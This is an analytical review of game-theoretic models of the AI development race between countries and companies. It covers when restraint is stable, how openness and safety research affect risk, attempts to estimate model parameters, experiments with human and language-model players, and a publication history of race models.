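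Officials deciding whether to tolerate espionage or share research with a rival would get opposite advice in the two cases. Stafford and colleagues added that openness could make a hopeless laggard dangerous. They warned against generalizing too far from their results, and thought reducing enmity might work better than trying to widen or narrow the gap between rivals.

In the same model, safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose that enmity is 0.3 and that one state is ahead. If the newest version of the technology has a 21% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states can refrain from using it. If researchers cut that chance to 16%, both states deploy at the limit of their ability. With the other values that Stafford and colleagues used in their example, the risk of disaster over the whole race rises from about 4% to about 17%. Further safety improvements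 then reduce the risk from this higher level.

### When rivals can respond to each other

Fudenberg and Koh reached a more favourable conclusion about openness, largely because their two firms can react to what they see. Each firm sets its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1, and sets a capability threshold that rises over time. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any time. The chance of this per unit of time, called the hazard, can grow as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

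When both firms are level at the threshold, they can either pace, which means advancing together at speed g without risk, or race. Racing together makes their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is below this amount, either firm does better by abandoning joint restraint, so lasting restraint is not an equilibrium.

The other threshold is (1 − g)α, the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing to speed g while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is above this threshold, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so perpetual racing is not an equilibrium. Unlike in the single-choice RAND model, the danger depends only on the leading firm's capability, so a leader that slows down becomes safer until its rival catches up. When the hazard is between the two thresholds, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

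With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is a constant 0.3 whenever a firm is above the threshold, only racing is an equilibrium. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and at the same hazard, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Faster safety research helps because it lets firms advance quickly without taking risks, so they give up less by showing restraint. In the example from Stafford and colleagues, it instead reduced the downside of haste.

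Firms often have more capable systems than the ones they have released. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh added a lag between developing a capability and deploying it, and let rivals see only what a firm has deployed. In the middle range, restraint depends on each firm's threat to race if the other does. With a lag of L, a firm can race in secret for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. Restraint then lasts only if the lag is short enough.

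The longest lag that restraint can survive depends on the hazard. With the values above, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, it is about 0.09 when the hazard is 0.6 and about 0.35 when it is 0.8, in arbitrary units of time. If the hazard is below the middle range, no amount of transparency makes restraint stable, and if it is above that range, restraint can survive any lag.

Fudenberg and Koh concluded that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to resident evaluators from an outside group such as METR, which assesses the risks of frontier models. But their model leaves out the main danger of openness in the Oxford model, which is that a firm may be alarmed to learn that a rival is unexpectedly close. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know from the start that they are level.

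### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

People often deny that a large enough danger makes restraint possible, so the point is not obvious. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two people who denied it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable in a tight race, because falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. Hunter Ash, a commentator on AI, argued in 2026 that building AGI and using it are the same act, so a country can't deter a rival by keeping its own AGI in reserve. Ash thought restraint would make sense only if the probability of doom were well above 50%.

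Under the post's threshold for stable restraint, W/(W + D), Ash's figure of 50% implies that a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good.

Aschenbrenner worries about losing the race. In the post's model, how bad losing is doesn't affect which game the rivals are playing, because a country deciding whether to break a mutual pause compares pausing with building alone, and it doesn't lose to its rival in either case. But it does affect how much a country must trust its rival before pausing. Suppose winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth −9, and the builder has a 20% chance of losing control. If losing the race is worth −1, a country should pause when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If losing is worth −5, that threshold rises to 71%. The game is a stag hunt in both cases, but Aschenbrenner would be right that the agreement is harder to keep when losing is worse.

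Other assumptions produce different games. If losing is only half as bad as winning is good, and the chance of losing control is below about 3%, both countries prefer a race to a mutual pause, so they have nothing to negotiate. If the loser's AI can still cause a disaster after the winner has built a safe one, mutual restraint can be the only equilibrium within a range of high risk.

Root started with a prisoner's dilemma and added repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs. Each addition made the rivalry worse. In the model from Abraham and colleagues, repeated play can instead ease the rivalry because it allows retaliation. An official who consulted RAND's two models within a year of each other could therefore have drawn different conclusions about whether a long race is easier to restrain than a short one.

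*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows for unequal rivals. Two states each choose to race or pause, and the result depends on the gap in their capabilities, the winner's advantage, uncertainty about the technology, and the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win. If the relative harm is very large, both pause. They both race if it is small, especially when they are evenly matched. Between these extremes, they sometimes face a coordination game. In other cases, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. An agreement would then need a penalty or incentive only for the laggard.

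That model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The figure comes from surveys in which the median forecast of human extinction is often around 5%, but 38% to 51% of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance to comparably bad outcomes. In the LessWrong model, restraint is stable at a 15% risk if a disaster is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, but at a 5% risk it would have to be at least 19 times as bad.

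Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, came to a conclusion that seems to contradict all of this: making the catastrophe worse does nothing to slow the race. In Tan's model, AGI is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, everyone loses D. The follower gets a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

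follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term (1 − π)D is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it cancels when the country compares the two. The country prefers to lead once V is above I/[(1 − 2S)π]. But the leader's payoff is positive only if V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because countries deploy there even though they expect a net loss.

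Suppose I = 8, π = 0.8, S = 0.1 and D = 100. A country deploys once V passes 12.5, although deployment is worthwhile only when V is above about 39. If the catastrophe becomes ten times worse, the country still deploys once V passes 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile only when V is above about 289.

Beliefs about safety can make each side more willing to deploy. If the follower gets no share, and each side thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 70% chance, each would deploy at D = 100 however little AGI was worth. In this case a larger catastrophe makes deployment more attractive, because each side wants to prevent the other from causing it.

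Tan's conclusion and RAND's are compatible, because in the RAND model too, the shared cost no longer affects a country's choice once the other country has accelerated. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race begins, whereas Tan's model takes the rival's acceleration as given. Tan and RAND disagree about whether both sides can still hold back.

The policy advice differs accordingly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that growing concern about losing control should make a moratorium more feasible. Tan argues that even a serious accident short of extinction would not deter anyone, and recommends two measures that do not cancel out of the comparison: making whoever deploys unsafe AGI liable for the harm, and sharing the prize. In the example with D = 100, the suicide region disappears once the follower's share reaches about 42%.

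### How far the modellers' reply succeeds

Modellers can reply that a conclusion that reverses when its assumptions change is still useful, because it shows people what they disagree about. Abraham and colleagues offered their model as a neutral way to separate the risks of the technology itself from the risks that come from incentives, which international coordination might reduce. Stafford and colleagues said their analysis should help identify dangerous moments in a race, when governments should consider the full range of policies.

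This reply works fairly well for the prisoner's dilemma. Ash and the post's author could see that much of their disagreement is about how bad a disaster would be compared with how good winning would be. Tan and RAND differ on whether a rival has irrevocably committed itself to racing, which diplomats and intelligence agencies can investigate. People can make progress on both questions without a precise estimate.

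Comparing the models is less informative about openness because they differ in several ways at once, including whether rivals can respond to what they learn, whether they can wait for safer technology, and how much they already know. A reader who compares two of them can't easily tell which difference is responsible for the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend an existing model, which is more informative because it isolates one new parameter. But an official who learned that the answer depends on decisiveness would still not know how decisive the race to build AGI is.

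The reply also adds little to the conclusions that hold up best. Most of these models imply that a race is safer when rivals care less about losing, which is useful but hardly surprising, and there is an exception. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, β measures how much a rival's progress hurts a firm. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 in the example with g = 0.5 lowers the minimum hazard for restraint from 0.5 to 0.25, because firms gain less from racing together when they do each other more harm. The reversals in *Safety Not Guaranteed* are more interesting, but an official would have to know the laggard's enmity and ability before acting on them.

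The charge is therefore mostly right about the models as sources of specific advice. It is less convincing as an explanation of their small influence, because most of these contradictions appeared after the US restricted chip exports in October 2022. Stafford and colleagues presented their work at a conference in 2021, but their draft dates from November 2022, and the other later models are newer. Officials working on the export controls could have noticed the reversals within the Oxford model and the Han group's model, but hardly the disagreements among the later models.

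## Attempts to measure the parameters

To give specific advice, the published race models need values for six main quantities between them.

| Quantity | What could stand for it | Has anyone estimated it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the lead | The gap between rivals' best models on the same tests | Yes, but the estimates conflict |
| Probability of disaster | Nothing direct, only people's judgements | Many people have guessed, from 0% to 100% |
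| Return to cutting safety | The computing power, staff and time that developers spend on safety | Apparently not; modellers assume a value |
| First-mover advantage | For companies, profits and share prices after an early release; for states, nothing comparable | Only indirectly, from assumed behaviour |
| Enmity | What leaders would give up to stop a rival from winning | Apparently not |
| Chance of detection | The share of deliberately planted violations that inspectors find | Apparently not |

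Outsiders can use public data to track how far ahead the leader is. Nobody can observe the frequency of a disaster that has never happened. Evidence on the other four parameters could exist in principle, but most of it would be private.

### The size of the lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into an index of capability. Every leading model on this index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

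By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). It reported that the two countries had swapped the lead several times since early 2025, and that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The index measured the gap with Arena scores, which come from people choosing between different models' answers, according to Fortune (2026). The two results are partly compatible, because a gap of a few per cent could still take months to close, but they differ on whether China has ever led.

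SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* compared three data sources in March 2026 and found gaps between American and Chinese models ranging from 1.4% to 6.8%. It also found that developers' own reports overstate their models' scores by about 5 percentage points, an error about as large as the gap. American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly in how much they overstated scores, so the errors may roughly cancel out when both scores come from developers.

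Recent reports also differ on whether China is catching up with the United States. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record. The next month, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on training models with the outputs of American ones.

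These figures mostly describe released models. In the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model with hidden progress, the important lead is the one a firm has built in secret. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, put some limit on how far behind a rival can be in the AI it uses. Since January 2026, the best of them have been an average of four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. A rival with enough computers can run these models, though it may not be able to build the next one.

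### The probability of disaster

The available estimates of the probability of disaster are opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared an audience at Harvard with AI researchers surveyed in 2023, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the question those researchers had answered. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collected the views of prominent individuals. The last two rows below come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They concern a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

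| Who gave the estimate | What they were estimating | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,321 AI researchers | Human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2%, range 0% to 100% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same | Median about 50% |
| 241 language models | The same as the researchers | Median 10% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | AI turning out catastrophic | 20% |
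| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation | 10% to 25% |
| AI Futures Project | Catastrophe during a takeoff at full speed | 75% |
| AI Futures Project | The same, if governments cap each company's risk | About 40% |

The language models' answers varied much less than the researchers' answers, and 90% of the models' answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. This similarity is weak evidence that the answers are right, because the models were trained on many of the same texts. The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about the subject, which probably explains much of its pessimism.

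Wording also has a large effect on forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a survey in which the median dates for the full automation of labour and for machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person were more than 69 years apart. Definitions of catastrophe also vary. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, which is far less severe than extinction.

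A race model needs a value for how much haste adds to the risk, and most of these estimates don't provide one. The AI Futures Project's two figures do, though they are still judgements. They imply that slower and more careful development would cut the risk by 35 percentage points.

The estimates differ enough to change the advice. In the Han group's short race, regulation is useful when the probability of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Using the table's figures for that probability puts Bengio's and Amodei's estimates in the range where the group advised against regulation, and both of the AI Futures Project's estimates in the range where the group advised regulating.

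### How much time a developer saves by cutting safety

The Han group usually assumed that an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, so it would finish an 18-month race in 12 months. A more recent model implies a much smaller saving. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumed that an AI company spends 50% of its computing power on making its models more capable, 5% on safety research and the rest on customers. Computing power doubles every six months, and a company must quadruple its research computing to double its pace. If a company moved its entire safety share into capability research, Gan's formula would give a takeoff time in months of

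T = 12 log₂[1 + √(50/55) × (2^1.5 − 1)] ≈ 17.5.

The company would save about two weeks out of 18 months, which makes it only 1.03 times as fast.

In the Han group's model, at a speed of 1.03, the range in which regulation is useful runs from about 3% to 68%, so someone who accepted Bengio's 20% would now favour regulation.

The Oxford model measures the lead relative to what a team would gain by dropping every precaution. Epoch's smallest figure for the gap between the United States and China is four months. If dropping all precautions saves six months, that lead is 4/6, or 0.67, and with public information and an enmity of 1, the leader runs a 33% risk of disaster. If dropping them saves only two weeks, the leader can be completely safe and still win. Using the model therefore requires knowing how much time a team would save by dropping all precautions, as well as the size of the lead.

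The two assumptions differ partly because they cover different kinds of corner-cutting. Gan's 5% covers only computing power, but a careless company might also skip months of testing before a release. AI companies could measure this fairly easily from their own records, but outsiders would have to rely on what the companies disclosed.

### Prizes, enmity and detection

Gan inferred how strongly the prize motivates companies from how fast they race. At the assumed pace, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083, where a total hazard of 0.1 means roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe. A company that refuses to slow down must have some reason to accept the extra hazard. Impatience and the fact that each company bears only part of the danger account for just 0.0075 of the 0.083. Gan attributed the rest to competition for commercial leadership.

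Gan assumed a 50% research share and chose the strength of competition that would produce it. This method would be informative if that figure came from data on real companies. Stock prices might provide better evidence, for example if a company's value fell when a rival released a stronger model. They would be of little use for estimating what a state gains by getting AGI first, because military dominance isn't traded on a market.

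Enmity is even harder to measure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* combines it with other factors, such as how quickly a technical lead becomes a military one, in a single "winner's advantage" between 0 and 1. Its charts use values of 1 and 0.7 as illustrations. Researchers could ask leaders how bad a rival's victory would be, but leaders would have reasons to exaggerate. Researchers could also look at what a government gives up to slow a rival down, such as its companies' chip sales, but that would also depend on how close the government thinks the race is and whether it thinks the policy works.

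Published incidents can't be used to estimate the chance of detection, because they include only the violations that somebody found. Inspectors could estimate it by planting violations and counting how many their colleagues caught. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that includes safety audits, which might eventually produce some evidence on detection.

### Models that take their numbers from a scenario

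At least three models from late 2026 have numbers for all their parameters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) and Gan's model all use the AI Futures Project's judgements: an 18-month takeoff, a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed and about 40% under a cap on risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* also uses the project's estimate of a six-month lag between rival countries, which is close to Epoch's average. Because the models share these inputs, any agreement between them is not independent support for their conclusions.

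In Gan's main example, three competing companies get through the takeoff in 18 months. A rule that limited the computing power they all used for capability research would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Gan labelled each input as assumed, fitted or taken from the scenario, and wrote that the numbers "are not estimates". One fitted parameter, the amount that safety researchers learn each month, is given to six decimal places (0.086116). Gan chose this value to match the judgement that a cap would reduce the risk to 40%, and did not derive it from data.

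Gan also tested other values. Competition explains about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, but only 44% when it is 25%. These figures average two ways of dividing the blame between competition and the companies' disregard for danger to others. If the probability is below about 11.8%, no strength of competition makes companies choose the assumed pace. At least half of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a lower figure, though in answer to a somewhat different question. The model also cannot be fitted to that pace if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.

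### How people play the race

Race models also make assumptions about behaviour that researchers can test directly. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did so in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July 2026. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338 people, 44% of them from South Africa.

Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The payoffs for each round came from the Han group's basic model and ranged from 0.6 to 2.4 points. Unsafe earned more than Safe whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players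 split the prize.

Only a winner could then lose everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Even when the maximum risk is 90%, cutting corners a little can raise a player's expected score. In a nine-round race against someone who is always safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize but runs a 10% risk of losing it. That player's expected score is about 99 points, compared with 59 for a player who is always safe.

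Participants chose Unsafe about 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results. They had predicted in advance that participants would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task would be related to how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

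The theory predicted people's choices poorly. With its standard settings, an evolutionary model of this game predicts Unsafe choices 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. To match people's choices more closely, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume much weaker imitation. In the best-fitting version, a player has only a 52% chance of copying someone who earns 10 points more.

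The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is fairly weak. It came from a search for patterns after the main predictions had failed. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were roughly one-third higher for each step they were behind. This was just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first moves (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggested instead that those who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

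Players responded more clearly to their opponent's previous choice. If the opponent had chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 1.8 times as high (p = 0.002). Fernández Domingos and Han cautioned that these associations do not prove causation, because every choice also depends on the earlier history of the race.

An experiment like this can test whether people respond to given payoffs as a model predicts. It can't measure the payoffs in a real AI race, because the experimenters set the payoffs themselves. The participants were also individuals with a few pounds at stake, and their recklessness could hurt only themselves. The head of an AI company answers to investors and could harm people outside the race.

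### How language models play it

In August 2026, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, described a repetition of the game with language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They compared the first five rounds in 60 records of play from each of seven models with the first five rounds in 340 human records.

People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in those rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so only 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, and Claude Opus 5 33%. Google's three Gemini models chose Unsafe between 73% and 83% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54%.

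Most of the models also varied less in how they played than people did. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to group records with similar sequences of moves, and found eleven groups. Human players appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano was less predictable, and 52% of its records fitted none of the groups. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every low-risk decision and safe in almost every high-risk one, so it responded to the maximum risk much more strongly than people did.

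When the researchers told a model to act as a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one, its rate of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An experimenter could therefore get nearly any rate of Unsafe choices from some of these models by changing a sentence in the prompt. Human players' own attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played.

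It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not report this test for the seven models in the main comparison.

Language models could still be a cheap way to try out many versions of a game before paying people to play it. In races run by Pham and colleagues, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The Han group's theory would instead suggest a steady rise as competitors are added. People or companies might behave quite differently from GPT-5-nano.

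### Intelligence Rising

Experiments with fixed payoffs leave out most of what governments and companies can do. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere began developing in the late 2010s, lets players do much more. Players usually form four teams, two representing states, such as the United States and China, and two representing technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its research effort between different kinds of AI and chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything. Teams commit to their choices before seeing the other teams' choices, and can keep some of their own secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes using dice, and tracks each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

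*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The three main facilitators listed what they had learned, and a fourth researcher helped them combine their lists. They concluded that races usually developed between companies, which stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. The race often split the teams into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side sometimes attacked to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate.

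In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Gruetzemacher and colleagues also reported that the games had made them more worried about war and more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. Players representing China tended to take safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States.

These are recollections, not measurements. The facilitators had filled in a record of events for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also designed the game, decided the results of players' actions and written the paper, and they acknowledged all of these as sources of bias. Some of the conclusions were partly built into the game. For instance, the facilitators concluded that governments react too slowly, but they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They had also deliberately made AI progress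 faster than they expected in reality.

The players were not typical decision-makers either. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed games for AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and students, but none for government, though a few officials may have played in other groups.

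In 2025, Gruetzemacher, one of the game's makers, told Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* that he would like to put it in front of people in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration, to help them see the need for some coordination on AI development. The game's length may be an obstacle. A full game lasts four to five hours and a shortened one about three, and Gruetzemacher said attempts to make it shorter had not worked.

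A role-playing game can reveal moves that a modeller forgot to include, such as stealing a rival's AI, which happened in almost every game. It can also give officials a sense of how a race might escalate. But it cannot measure the probability of an attack or the value of winning. If the losing side attacked in a third of the games, that rate would depend on the players, the facilitator and the rules as much as on how real states behave.

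### Replies to the calibration objection

Critics object that officials can't use a model to decide what to do if its inputs haven't been measured. This objection is clearly right about exact predictions, but modellers have some good replies.

One reply to the difficulty of measuring the parameters is to calculate the value at which the advice changes, then ask only whether the true value is above or below it. This works well for the threshold in the LessWrong post. Under that threshold, a mutual pause is stable at a 5% probability of disaster if disaster is at least 19 times as bad as winning is good. At 75%, disaster only has to be one-third as bad. Anyone who thinks that extinction is at least 20 times as bad as winning is good will therefore reach the same conclusion at any probability from 5% to 75%, and needs no better estimate. The reply fails for the Han group's model, because the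 plausible values lie on both sides of its thresholds.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adds that states act on the danger they perceive, which researchers can measure even if the true danger is unknown. It cites polls in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, and 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. These polls measure how many people are worried, but the parameter in the model is how bad a disaster is thought to be compared with winning. A government also may not share the public's view.

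Modellers can also prove results that hold for many values at once. Fudenberg and Koh derived limits on the probability of disaster by any given date that apply to every equilibrium of their game, so an official wouldn't have to know which equilibrium the firms would choose, but would still need to know something about the hazard. Tan argued that the main findings of the "suicide region" model would hold under different assumptions about how the value of AGI changes over time. The most disputed assumption is a different one, that the rival has already committed itself to racing. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, all but one of the main comparisons keep their direction when the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, which suggests that the direction of a result can be more reliable than its size.

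The lack of measurements is therefore a good reason not to treat any model's output as a forecast, but it is less clear that this explains why officials used the models so little. Governments have used climate models even though some important parts are poorly calibrated. Officials also had few chances to reject a race model because its numbers were poor, since most modellers before 2026 offered illustrations rather than estimates.

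## Publication and career records

Researchers published far more models of an AI race after 2020 than before, although the Oxford researchers who started the field seem to have published no new ones since 2023. The overall increase is inconsistent with one possible explanation for why calibrated models were scarce before 2026, which is that hardly anyone was building race models of any kind because formal modellers had left for AI companies, governments and policy institutes after about 2020.

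### Twenty-one models

A paper or report counts as a formal model here if it defines a game in which rival developers or states choose between racing and some kind of restraint, and derives or simulates what they will do. This definition excludes verbal arguments, payoff tables that only rank the outcomes, forum posts, overviews, and experiments with an existing game. Each model counts once, in the year of its first dated version.

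Some less familiar models pass the test. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows when a leading state can keep a rival out of a race by sharing some of its discoveries, as nuclear powers share civilian technology with states that give up nuclear weapons. The *Nicholas Emery-Xu* page on IDEAS, an economics index, lists a 2023 model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager of how the price of compute affects safety. *Both eyes open* (2023) is about regulatory markets, in which private regulators compete for business under government oversight.

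In the table below, "Oxford" covers the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and their co-authors elsewhere. GovAI began at Oxford and is now an independent non-profit. "Evolutionary" covers The Anh Han's group and work that builds on its papers. "Newcomers" are the economists, political scientists and RAND authors who entered the field in 2025 and 2026.

| Year | Model | Subject | Line |
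| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | *Racing to the precipice* | Precautions and information | Oxford |
| 2019 | Han and colleagues | When to regulate | Evolutionary |
| 2020 | Han and colleagues | Rewards and punishments | Evolutionary |
| 2020 | Cimpeanu and colleagues | Networks of developers | Evolutionary |
| 2021 | Han, Lenaerts and colleagues | Voluntary pledges | Evolutionary |
| 2021 | Bova and colleagues | Windfall clause | Other |
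| 2022 | Stafford and Trager | Sharing technology with a laggard | Oxford |
| 2022 | Stafford and colleagues | When to deploy a risky technology | Oxford |
| 2023 | Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager | Price of compute | Oxford |
| 2023 | *Both eyes open* | Regulatory markets | Evolutionary |
| 2023 | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Information and luck | Oxford |
| 2025 | Abraham and colleagues | Two countries choosing a pace | Newcomers |
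| 2025 | Tan | Pre-emption | Other |
| 2026 | *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Moratorium | Other |
| 2026 | Root | Sabotage and first strikes | Newcomers |
| 2026 | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Market size and structure | Newcomers |
| 2026 | *Racing to Ruin* | Stopping and trust | Newcomers |
| 2026 | Fudenberg and Koh | Adjustable speed | Newcomers |
| 2026 | Gan | Strength of competition | Newcomers |
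| 2026 | *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* | Limits on risk | Other |
| 2026 | *Agreements Have a Clock* | Timing of agreements | Other |

Grouping the same models by period gives these counts.

| Period | Oxford | Evolutionary | Newcomers | Other | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013–2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2019–2020 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2021–2022 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
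| 2023–2024 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2025–2026 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 21 |

Only four of the 21 models date from 2020 or earlier. The counts are minimums because they rest on searches of preprints and on the literature reviews in the modeling papers, and a missing paper from 2016 or 2017 would change the early totals noticeably. The counts would not show a decline under a looser inclusion rule. Such a rule could add Naudé and Dimitri's 2018 bidding contest, which does not discuss safety, LaCroix and Mohseni's 2020 model, three mostly verbal papers on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the LessWrong post on the same question, and the two experiments with the Han group's game. With these included, only six of 29 works would date from 2020 or earlier.

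Race models may still have become a smaller share of research on AI policy, which has grown enormously. There was also a lull in 2024, when no new model on the list appeared, although the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published the final version of the paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues. That December, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma" (a coordination game), but mainly in words. An observer at the end of 2024 could reasonably have thought that formal modelling was dying out.

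### Three separate histories

Oxford researchers produced one model in 2013, no more for almost nine years, and then four in 2022 and 2023. Robert Trager, a political scientist, is an author of all four, so the return to formal modelling depended heavily on him. If the Oxford researchers neglected such modelling, they did so mostly before 2022.

Han's group, made up of academics whose job is to publish, had no comparable gap. It published a new race model or extension each year from 2019 to 2021. Two overviews of evolutionary game theory, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) and *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), then presented the work to other researchers, each with a section on the AI race alongside other applications. In 2026 the group turned to experiments, publishing *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised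 AI Race Experiment* and *Humans Are More Diverse*.

The newcomers had different employers and funders. Fudenberg, at MIT, and Koh, at Columbia, acknowledge a US National Science Foundation grant. Bueno de Mesquita is dean of the University of Chicago's policy school, and his co-author Polborn is at Vanderbilt, according to UChicago Harris. RAND paid for the report by Abraham and colleagues from its own income and from gifts, including some that the grant-makers Open Philanthropy and Longview made or recommended.

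Advocates of a moratorium also took up modelling. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has seven authors, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Another, the philosopher Leonard Dung, had co-written *Against racing to AGI* the year before, which included a payoff table meant only to rank the outcomes. Dung, at least, moved towards formal modelling.

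Almost everyone on the list knew the 2013 model, but they made less use of each other's work. Stafford and Trager objected that the Han group's evolutionary approach doesn't model strategic choices and that it lets a process like natural selection weed out unsafe developers, whereas in their own model a failure harms everyone. Abraham and colleagues cite the Han group's work on incentives. The literature reviews in Fudenberg and Koh's two papers discuss several of the Oxford models but don't mention the Han group. An official who had asked in 2023 what race models implied for policy would therefore have got quite different answers from the two groups then active.

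### Much of the early work was verbal

In October 2020, Han and colleagues wrote that there had been a number of proposals and debates about managing a technology race but few formal models, and they cited only two. This is also evidence against the idea that formal modelling was once common and then declined.

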